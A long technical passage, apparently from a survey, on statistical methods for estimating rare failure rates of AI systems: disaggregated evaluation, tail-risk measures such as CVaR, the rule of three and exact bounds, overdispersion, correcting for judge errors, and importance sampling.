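The clustering was weaker elsewhere than in these examples. Kim and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, which here is the share of failures that would have to move to other values for every value to have an equal number. For the most uneven blank in each template, this share ranged from 21% to 98% across 17 combinations of model and template. Taking the most common answer also makes failures look more clustered, because it removes one-off slips and leaves the errors that a model makes repeatedly. The study therefore measures repeatable errors better than it measures all the errors a user would see.

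Even so, the results show why a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that a particular user will see few failures. A teacher whose worksheet always uses the fraction 2/7 would have far more trouble with gpt-oss-20b than its average suggests. Breaking the results down by topic or difficulty would not have revealed this. Kim and colleagues found it because their templates listed every possible value, so they could test them all, and they used the clustering to aim further samples at failure-prone inputs. Ordinary chatbot requests don't come with a list of possible values to test.

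### The limits of separate results

Disaggregated evaluation only helps if the tester knows the field well enough to choose the right groups. Kroll and Berzins doubt that software could find these groups by sorting similar cases together, because someone first has to decide what counts as similar, and no choice is right for all data. A paediatric pharmacist would think to separate questions about children's doses, but a general-purpose sorting program might group questions by length or politeness.

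Ready-made labels can also be too broad. Yu and colleagues cite research in which requests labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct types, such as planning an attack and role-playing a story. A single failure rate for that label still averages over different kinds of request, and it depends on how many of each the test includes.

Small groups give imprecise results. In the first chatbot example, a test of 1,000 questions included only 20 about doses. If the chatbot fails on four of them, the observed failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. With 200 dose questions and 40 failures, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%. Testers can include extra cases from a small group and give the group its normal weight when they calculate the overall average.

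Small samples also make good results uncertain. Microsoft's program made no errors on the lighter-skinned South African women in Gender Shades, but there were only about 27 of them. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

Adding more categories soon makes the groups too small. Five age bands, two sexes, ten languages and twenty topics give 2,000 combinations, so a test of 1,000 questions would leave at least half of them empty. With many small groups, one is also likely to look bad by chance. If 20 groups of 20 questions all have a true failure rate of 5%, there is a 79% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 15% or more. A tester who picks out the worst group should therefore test it again on new questions before concluding that the system treats it differently.

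### When the average is the right number

Even separate failure rates treat every failure as equally serious. Suppose System C causes 1 unit of harm in 1% of uses, and System D causes 100 units in 0.01% of uses. Judged by failure rate, D looks a hundred times safer. But the average harm per use is the same:

System C: 1% × 1 = 0.01 units

System D: 0.01% × 100 = 0.01 units

A good argument for choosing between systems by this average is that the expected total harm equals the average harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. This is true whether the harm comes in many small losses or a few large ones, and even if failures tend to happen together. Suppose System E causes 2 units of harm in 1% of uses, an average of 0.02. Over a million uses, the expected total is 20,000 units for E and 10,000 for D, so choosing E to avoid D's large losses doubles the expected harm.

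The argument is strongest for an organisation that handles many cases and can make up for each loss. For example, a large shop whose payment software sometimes overcharges customers can refund them all, and its accounts depend on the total. Over a million uses, the shop can expect about 100 of D's large losses, usually between 80 and 120 if the losses are independent, so the average predicts its costs well.

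This argument supports using average harm, but most safety tests report the average number of failures. To calculate average harm, testers have to measure how serious each failure is. Of the 36 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 give a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on the judgement of their creators or of a language model, or give no reason.

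A severity scale from 1 to 5 should specify how much worse each level is than the one below. If an outcome at level 5 does a hundred times as much harm as one at level 1, averaging the scores counts it as only five times as bad. Yu and colleagues point to better-established scales in other fields, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in medicine. They also show how to convert failure rates into money, estimating that harmful outputs could cost a medium-sized platform on the order of $10,000 a year under typical assumptions about severity. Such an estimate allows comparisons but depends heavily on those assumptions.

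### When losses don't add up

Judging a system by its average makes sense only if later gains can make up for earlier losses. They can't make up for a death, or for a loss that puts a company out of business. Suppose a company has reserves worth 50 units, earns 0.02 units per use, and has to pay for any harm its system does. Systems C and D have the same average cost per use, but with System C the company's reserves will almost certainly grow. With System D, a single loss in the first 2,500 uses would bankrupt the company, and the chance of that is about 22%.

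The calculation leaves out the harm from bankruptcy. If it included everything that people lose when the company closes, D's average harm would be higher than C's. But the tester would have to put a number on every irreversible harm, and the choice of system might then depend entirely on a number that people disagree about.

The average also doesn't show who is harmed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that involved a mistaken face-recognition match. In one case, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. The Federation also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters.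 Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. A lower overall error rate would not compensate the people such a system repeatedly accuses, especially if the benefits go to others.

Rare, large losses also make the average hard to measure. In a test of 10,000 uses, System D has a 37% chance of causing no harm, and the tester would then estimate its average harm as zero. Testers may therefore want to look at the worst outcomes separately. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

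### Quantiles and CVaR

A quantile is the loss that a stated share of uses don't exceed. If the 99% quantile is 5 units, at least 99% of uses cause a loss of 5 units or less. People in finance call this figure value at risk. It doesn't depend on how large the losses above it are, so it stays at 5 whether the worst loss is 6 units or 6 million.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills this gap by averaging the losses within a stated worst fraction of uses. If Q(u) is the loss at the point that marks off the worst fraction u, then CVaR over the worst fraction α is

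CVaR = (1/α) × ∫₀^α Q(u) du

The integral adds up the losses in the worst fraction, and dividing by α turns the total into an average. The table gives both measures for Systems C and D.

| Worst fraction of uses | Quantile, C | Quantile, D | CVaR, C | CVaR, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

In the worst 1% of uses, C loses 1 unit every time. D loses 100 units in one of every hundred of those uses and nothing in the rest, so its average loss there is also 1. CVaR differs between the two systems only over a smaller fraction, such as the worst 0.01% of uses, where it is 1 for C and 100 for D. A developer who reports CVaR over the worst 1% could truthfully say that the systems have equal tail risk, so the tester needs to choose the fraction before seeing the results, or report several.

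At 0.1% and 0.01%, the quantile misleadingly makes D look safer than C, because D's losses are so rare that they fall beyond the cut-off.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing systems by stochastic dominance avoids the need to choose one fraction. A system has first-order dominance over another if, for every size of loss, its chance of exceeding that size is no higher, and for at least one size it is lower. Neither C nor D dominates the other, because D is less likely to cause any loss at all, but C is less likely to cause a loss of more than 1 unit.

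One system second-order dominates another if its CVaR is no higher for every worst fraction and lower for at least one. C dominates D in this sense because their CVaRs are equal for any fraction of 1% or more, and C's is lower for any smaller fraction. Anyone who is risk-averse, meaning that each further unit of loss matters at least as much to them as the one before, will therefore find C at least as good as D. Someone who cares only about the average will be indifferent between them.

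A system with second-order dominance over another can't have higher average harm, because the worst 100% of uses is all of them. Sometimes neither system dominates. System E, for example, has twice D's average harm, but its CVaR over the worst 0.01% of uses is 2 units, while D's is 100. Someone then has to decide how much extra average harm to accept to avoid the largest losses.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2024. Strict dominance is rare in real data because the curves for two models often cross. They therefore measured how far each model falls short of dominating each of the others, and ranked the models by their average shortfall. They also tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

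In one experiment, Nitsure and colleagues compared how well 12 models followed instructions, using eight automatic measures and 5,000 test cases. Flan-T5 came close to last in the rankings based on dominance. It came sixth by mean win rate, a common method that counts how often a model beats the others but ignores how badly it loses. The researchers conclude that counting wins can overrate risky models.

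The paper's second experiment measured toxic language from five models, with ten sampled answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. The first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed, so giving the tail more weight made little difference. The mix of prompts mattered more. MosaicML's MPT model did best on prompts that were already toxic, and the smallest Llama 2 model did best on harmless ones. MPT also came first on the combined set, but about half of those prompts were toxic, which is unlikely to match ordinary use.

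Nitsure and colleagues combine several measures by replacing each score with its rank among the scores of all the models. This puts the measures on a common scale but discards the size of the losses. The losses of Systems C and D would all fall near the bottom of that scale, whether they were 1 unit or 100, and D would look better because it has fewer of them. The researchers also rank the models on each measure separately, which avoids this problem.

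### Setting a limit on risk

The measures above describe a system's losses, while distribution-free risk control uses test data to choose a setting that keeps those losses below a limit. "Distribution-free" means the method assumes nothing about the shape of the loss distribution, so it works for common small losses and for rare large ones.

Suppose the health chatbot gives each question a risk score and passes the question to a nurse if the score is above a threshold. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the average loss in use will be below 5%, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 100%. She tries the chatbot on n new questions and calculates an upper bound for each threshold:

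upper bound = observed average loss + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n))

With 1,000 questions, the second term is 3.9 percentage points, so a threshold passes only if the observed average loss is below about 1.1%. The developer starts with the most cautious threshold, which sends nearly everything to the nurse, and relaxes it one step at a time. She stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the one before it. Testing the thresholds in this fixed order keeps the overall confidence at 95%, even though she tries several.

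The same approach can limit CVaR instead of the average, but doing so requires much more data. One simple method puts an error margin around the whole distribution of losses. With fewer than about 15,000 questions, that margin is wider than 1%, so the method can't rule out that every use in the worst 1% has the largest possible loss. More refined methods need fewer questions, but any method needs data that includes some of the rare cases it is meant to control.

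The guarantee also requires the questions people ask in use to come from the same distribution as the test questions. If the hospital's share of dose questions rises from 2% to 10%, the 95% confidence no longer applies. A limit on the average also doesn't protect each group. To limit the risk for parents asking about doses, the developer has to repeat the procedure on dose questions alone, and the 20 in her original test would be far too few.

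## What do few or no failures in a test prove?

A system that passes every trial in a test may still fail at times, and the number of trials determines how high its true failure rate could be. If the health chatbot had answered all 20 of its dose questions safely, for example, its true failure rate on such questions could still have been as high as 14%.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing n trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

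(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%, and a system with that failure rate would still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, unless the tester can use a shortcut such as importance sampling.

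Doctors have used the rule since at least 1983, when Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with a complication rate of zero. They advised using it for more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%. With 10 patients, the figures are 30% and 26%.

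The 95% describes how hard the test is to pass, not the chance that the true rate is below the bound. If 100 companies each submitted a system that fails 0.3% of the time, about five of the systems would get through 1,000 trials without a failure.

The rule can also make a system look worse than the evidence warrants. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism grows when people combine several bounds. Suppose an agent uses five tools in every run, and a tester has tried each tool 1,000 times without a failure. The rule gives each tool an upper bound of 0.3%, and adding the five bounds gives 1.5% for the chance that some tool fails. But if the five failure rates added up to 0.3%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in all 5,000 trials, so the correct bound on the total is 0.3%.

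### When the test finds a failure or two

If a test finds k failures, the tester looks for the failure rate at which k or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

The solution is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound. When k = 0, the equation is the one used to derive the rule of three. The table gives the bounds for a test of 1,000 trials.

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that bound |
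|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 17,000 |

After one failure, the bound is nearly five times the observed rate. After ten, it is less than twice the observed rate.

These bounds don't hold if a tester keeps extending the test until the result looks good. Suppose she wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure. She sees one failure, so she extends the test to 4,742 trials, which is enough to support the same claim if there are no more failures. Either plan alone would pass a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% only 5% of the time. If she starts with the first plan and switches to the second after one failure, she will pass it 7.6% of the time. She can avoid this by choosing the length of the test in advance, or by using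 stricter limits that allow for the extension. If the developer repairs the system after the failure, the count should start again because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Researchers more often use a simpler formula. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, then

95% interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this approach for tests of language models, most of which had no error bars at the time. But the formula is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the system never fails. With one failure in 1,000, it runs from −0.10% to 0.30%. For the same result, the exact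 two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the formula on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, where the true success rates were known. A 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. The formula's intervals did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, also gave intervals that were too narrow. It can't help when a test has no failures, because resampling 1,000 passes only produces more passes.

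The problem is worse for safety tests than these figures suggest, because the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and few were close to either end. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%. Then 37% of tests with 1,000 trials will have no failures, and in those tests the interval will shrink to zero and miss the true rate. A supposed 95% interval will therefore be right at most 63% of the time. Its reliability depends on the expected number of failures, which is only one here.

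Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, another standard formula, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limits of these intervals are 0.38% and 0.37%, and the exact two-sided limit is also 0.37%. The researchers find the exact method a little too cautious in general, but it is better for a safety claim to be too cautious than not cautious enough.

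### Many answers to a few prompts

All these formulas assume independent trials. A tester who draws ten answers to each of 100 prompts has 1,000 answers, but they may amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. If every prompt has the same failure probability, as in System A, seeing no failures gives a bound of 0.3%. If each prompt either always fails or never does, as in System B, nine of the ten answers to each prompt add no information, so the tester has only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. If she doesn't know how failures vary between prompts, she can claim only the 3% bound.

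The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. If the tester draws 10,000 answers to each of her 100 prompts and sees no failures, the bound on the average failure rate is three in a million for those prompts, but still 3% for prompts of that kind in general.

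Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three sets of questions. Ordinary error bars account for chance in which questions a test includes. They were valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, which treats the test's questions as fixed. According to NIST, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

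The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The difficulties are treated as random draws from a bell curve, and the width of that curve measures the variation between questions. The remaining variation is between runs of the same question. This method gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, in exchange for more assumptions. It also produces an estimate of each question's difficulty. On a test of graduate-level science, these estimates had only a weak relationship with the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen, so people may be poor at guessing which questions a model will find hard.

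A mixed model is less useful when a test finds no failures, because the data then contain almost no information about how much the failure probabilities vary, so the bound depends largely on the assumed bell curve.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply similar reasoning to agents. Both also worked on the Thinkingbox study. If a tester runs M tasks N times each, and p is the success probability on a task, then

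variance of the average = [variance of p between tasks]/M + [average of p(1 − p)]/(MN)

More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In the paper's example, 20 simulated tasks with success probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 had 20 runs each, and the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. By the formula, going from 20 to 100 runs per task would lower the expected standard error only from 6.8 to 6.5 points, while going from 20 to 40 tasks would lower it to 4.8.

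A tester who wants to estimate the average from a fixed number of answers should therefore use as many different prompts as possible. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that their formula assumes the tasks are drawn independently from one population, and that more runs can't make up for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Different prompts can be related too. A developer might write 20 scenarios and reword each 50 times, or ask several questions about one passage of text. Miller suggests using clustered standard errors, which allow for similar results within each group. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, notes that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. If the standard error is three times as large, 1,000 questions give only about as much precision as 111 independent ones. But Bowyer and colleagues found that even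 clustered intervals were too narrow when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tried.

### Overdispersion

A tester can use a Beta-Binomial model to describe cases between Systems A and B. It assumes that each prompt's failure probability comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean m and concentration κ. A high κ means that all the prompts have nearly the same failure probability. A κ close to zero means that nearly every prompt either always fails or never does. If the tester draws N answers to a prompt picked at random, then

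variance of the number of failures = N m(1 − m) × [1 + (N − 1)/(κ + 1)]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent trials with one fixed rate. The overdispersion, in brackets, multiplies that variance by 5.5 when there are ten answers per prompt and κ = 1. The table shows how κ affects the bound when 100 prompts with ten answers each produce no failures.

| Concentration κ | 95% upper bound on the average failure rate |
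|---|---|
| Very high (as in System A) | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| Close to 0 (as in System B) | 3.0% |

A test with no failures can't reveal κ, so the tester has to estimate it from other tests. Broadwater and Broadwater's results for Gemma give a rough estimate of about 1.7. That value would lead to 286 failing prompts in their long run and 98 in their short one, and they found 290 and 84. It makes the bound in the example 0.8%, nearly three times what the rule of three gives for 1,000 answers. A different model or set of prompts could have a very different κ.

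In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (ICML 2026), Buran and Čadek looked for overdispersion that remains after allowing for each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. On both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test for agents, the Beta-Binomial model fitted the results much better than a model that assumes independent runs. The rankings of the agents hardly changed, but the usual methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

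*HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether programs can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, had a similar result. Repeated attempts by the same program on the same vulnerability were more alike than independent runs should be. This can happen even if no run influences another, because a program may be unusually good or bad at a particular vulnerability, beyond what its general ability and the vulnerability's general difficulty would predict.

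### Failures that the judge misses

The calculations so far assume that the judge detects every failure. Suppose it misses half of them. If it flags nothing in 1,000 trials, the 0.3% bound applies only to failures it can detect. The bound on all failures is twice as high, 0.6%.

The tester also has to know how many failures the judge misses, but she may have few real failures to check it against. If the judge catches five of ten known failures, its true detection rate could be as low as 22%. The bound would then be about 1.3%.

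False alarms matter once the judge has flagged something. Let s be the share of failures that the judge flags, f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake, and q the share of all answers that it flags. If p is the true failure rate, then q = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen estimator to correct for errors in medical tests, and the same correction works for a judge that grades AI answers. Suppose a judge flags 150 of 10,000 answers, or 1.5%, as failures. If it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the corrected failure rate is (1.5% − 1%)/(80% − 1%), or about 0.63%, less than half the reported rate.

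This correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If the 1% false-alarm rate comes from a test in which the judge wrongly flagged 5 of 500 safe answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the corrected failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. Having people check all 150 flagged answers is better because it removes the false alarms directly. They should also check a random sample of the answers that passed. If they find no failures among 500 of these, the failure rate in this group could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or about 59 missed failures among the 9,850 answers that passed.

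A judge's error rates on one set of answers may also not hold for another. When Broadwater and Broadwater compared the judge with a human scorer, the judge wrongly flagged 16% of the safe answers. But in their test of Gemma, it flagged only 0.63% of all answers, so the rate at which it wrongly flagged safe answers must have been far lower there. Putting 16% into the formula would give a negative failure rate.

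Asking a model judge for several verdicts on each answer doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may make the same mistake every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested two ways to estimate a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts and compared the results with human labels. The method that treated the verdicts as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31, because it counted consistency as evidence of accuracy. The other, a Beta-Binomial method, did better but still underestimated the total in 26 settings.

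Judges can also differ in how strict they are. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating each judge's strictness along with each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Otherwise, a model with a lenient judge can outrank a better model with a strict one, and collecting more data from the same judges won't correct the ranking.

### Testing for very high reliability

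Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone can't establish the reliability that the most critical software needs, and Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument the same year. Suppose a flight-control program is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a dangerous failure to show that it meets this limit. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

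In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the developer would need about 435 million miles, using the exact bound.

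*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites another figure from the RAND study. Self-driving cars that really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer.

A large fleet can eventually drive hundreds of millions of miles, but its software will change along the way, so the early miles are evidence about an older version. Zhao and colleagues reject projecting an improving trend forward to the latest version, because an update can make a system worse, and nobody would know until the next failure. Chatbot developers can run millions of trials much more cheaply than car makers can, but they still need prompts different enough to count as separate trials and a judge that makes almost no mistakes.

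### Adding evidence from outside the test

The RAND calculation uses only the miles driven. Engineers usually know more than that about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them include this knowledge. The engineers start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But a full prior requires a probability for every possible rate, and few engineers could justify so much detail. If they choose a prior because it makes the mathematics easy, it may contain optimistic assumptions they didn't intend. When the data include few or no failures, these assumptions can determine the result.

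Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao and colleagues' version, engineers state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε, along with the lowest rate that is physically possible. The method considers every prior that fits these statements and picks the one that gives the least support to the safety claim. To claim that the rate is no higher than p after n miles without a death, the worst case is a car that either exactly meets the target or is only just worse than p:

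confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the claim is only that the car is at least as safe as they are. The table shows how many miles the formula requires for 95% confidence in that claim. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two are calculated from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles without a death |
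|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

With 50% prior confidence, the engineers need to drive almost the same distance as RAND's 275 million miles. At 90%, they need fewer miles entirely because of the prior, and at 95% they don't need to drive at all. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify being 90% sure, before road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers.

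Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from a separate safety system that uses no machine learning and can stop the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods and look up how often similar systems, verified the same way, were later found to have faults. A similar argument applies to some agents. If a short, fixed program prevents an agent from paying out more than $50, engineers can be very confident in that limit without running millions of trials, but the program gives them no such confidence in the advice the agent offers customers.

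The method requires far more test miles after a failure. With one death, 90% prior confidence and a stricter limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, it requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for the exact bound.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is cautious for one purpose can be optimistic for another. Suppose engineers start out 90% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, and it then drives one million miles without a death. Under the correct worst-case prior, their confidence stays at 90%. If they instead use the prior that is worst for the car's average death rate, it rises to 96%. Under that prior, a bad car would kill about one person per million miles. A million miles without a death is good evidence against a car that dangerous, but almost no evidence against one that is slightly worse than a human driver.

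Engineers need similar care when they apply evidence from one version to the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim at 90% prior confidence. If engineers are certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million.

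Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, disputes that the conservative method is always conservative. He compared it with a more detailed model that has a separate accident rate for each driving condition and tracks how often the cars meet each one. After 500 miles with no accidents, the conservative method's estimate was slightly more optimistic than the detailed model's. After two accidents, it was so pessimistic that Popov considers it of little practical use. His example assumes roughly one accident per 150 to 750 miles, a far higher rate than that of real cars, so the size of these differences may not carry over. In the detailed model, the predicted accident rate can rise even after accident-free driving if the cars have started to spend more time in conditions where they have been tested little.

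## How can failures too rare for an ordinary test be estimated?

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses, and a tester wants to measure that rate with a standard error of one in a million. If p is the failure rate and ε is the standard error she wants, she needs about this many random samples:

n ≈ p/ε² = 0.00001 / 0.000001² = 10,000,000

If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, ten million samples will include about 100 failures. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the test finds. With 100 failures, the standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, however rare the failures are. If the system fails once in a million uses, the tester needs 100 million samples to find as many. She needs fewer samples if she makes failures more common in the test than they are in use, and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

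Rates this low are easy to misread. A system that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and one that is 99.999% reliable fails 10 times, a difference of two orders of magnitude. Kim and colleagues, who want to measure the higher level ("five nines"), describe the gap as one order of magnitude.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that input x comes up in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate μ is then a sum over all possible inputs:

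μ = Σ P(x) f(x)

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, which favours inputs that are likely to cause failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is now an average over inputs drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the input's weight. The tester draws n inputs from Q and calculates

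estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

If Q makes an input 50 times as common as it is in use, each failure on that input counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The two changes cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the test would approach μ.

The cancellation requires Q to give some probability to every input that can occur in use and cause a failure. This is the support condition:

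Q(x) > 0 whenever P(x) f(x) > 0

If Q never draws a particular input, failures on it add nothing to the estimate, and no weight can put them back.

Suppose that 0.1% of the questions people ask a health chatbot are about combining two medicines. The chatbot answers 5% of those questions harmfully and never fails on anything else, so its failure rate is 0.1% × 5% = 0.005%, or one in 20,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of finding no failures. A tester instead makes half of her 1,000 questions about combining medicines.

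| Kind of question | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Expected failures in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining medicines | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 25 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

If she finds 25 failures, her estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.005%, which is correct. The standard error is about 0.001 percentage points. An ordinary test would need roughly 500,000 questions to be as precise.

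### When one failure dominates the estimate

The same test can give a very inaccurate estimate if the tester has misjudged where the failures are. Suppose the chatbot also fails on one in 20,000 of the other questions, making its true failure rate about 0.01%. The test includes only 500 of these questions, so it has a 97.5% chance of finding none of these failures. The tester will then report about 0.005%, half the true rate, with the same small standard error as before. In the remaining 2.5% of tests, a single extra failure with a weight of 1.998 adds 0.2 percentage points, making the estimate about 20 times too high.

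These results still average 0.01%, so the method is unbiased, but almost every individual test produces a wrong estimate. The usual error margin doesn't reveal this, because the tester calculates the margin from the failures she found.

Kim and colleagues limit the weights with defensive sampling, which takes a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But the chatbot example shows that this limit may not be enough. With 1,000 samples and a true rate of 0.01%, the weights of all the failures should add up to about 0.1, so a single failure with a weight of 2 would make the estimate at least 20 times the true rate.

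The ideal Q would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give the right answer. But testers would already have to know the failure rate to build this Q. In practice, they approximate the ideal Q by changing either which inputs they test or how they sample the model's answers.

### Learning which inputs cause failures

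Kim and colleagues change the inputs. They had found that failures on their arithmetic templates clustered on a few values, and they used the cross-entropy method to find those values without testing every version of each problem. The method starts with no knowledge of where the failures are and learns from the ones it finds:

1. Give every value in each blank of the template the same probability.
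2. Draw a batch of problems and have the model answer them. Kim and colleagues tried batches of 500 to 100,000.
3. Pick out the failures. If there are none, keep the same probabilities for the next batch.
4. For each value, work out its share of the failures, using the weights to correct for values that the sampler already favours.
5. Move the value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share, and repeat from step 2 for ten rounds in all.
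6. Mix the result with the original distribution, which supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the final draws.
7. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, with a 99% confidence interval.

In the problem about a juggler's golf balls, the blank for the share of blue balls can be filled with any of 31 fractions, each with a starting probability of 3.2%. The fraction 2/7 accounts for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures. If that held in every batch, the probability of drawing 2/7 would rise to 11% after one round and 55% after ten. Mixing in 10% of the original distribution would lower it to 49%, about 15 times the probability in an ordinary test.

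The small steps in the fifth stage keep a few chance failures in an early batch from having too much influence on the sampler. The method adjusts each blank separately, so if a model fails only on certain combinations of values, the sampler will waste some draws on other combinations, but the weights remain correct.

### How much testing this saves

The method needed up to 156 times fewer inferences than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. Kim and colleagues count one inference per problem, however many answers go into the majority vote. The 156-fold reduction came from testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem template about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per problem. On the same template, the reduction was less than threefold with eight answers per problem and almost nonexistent with four.

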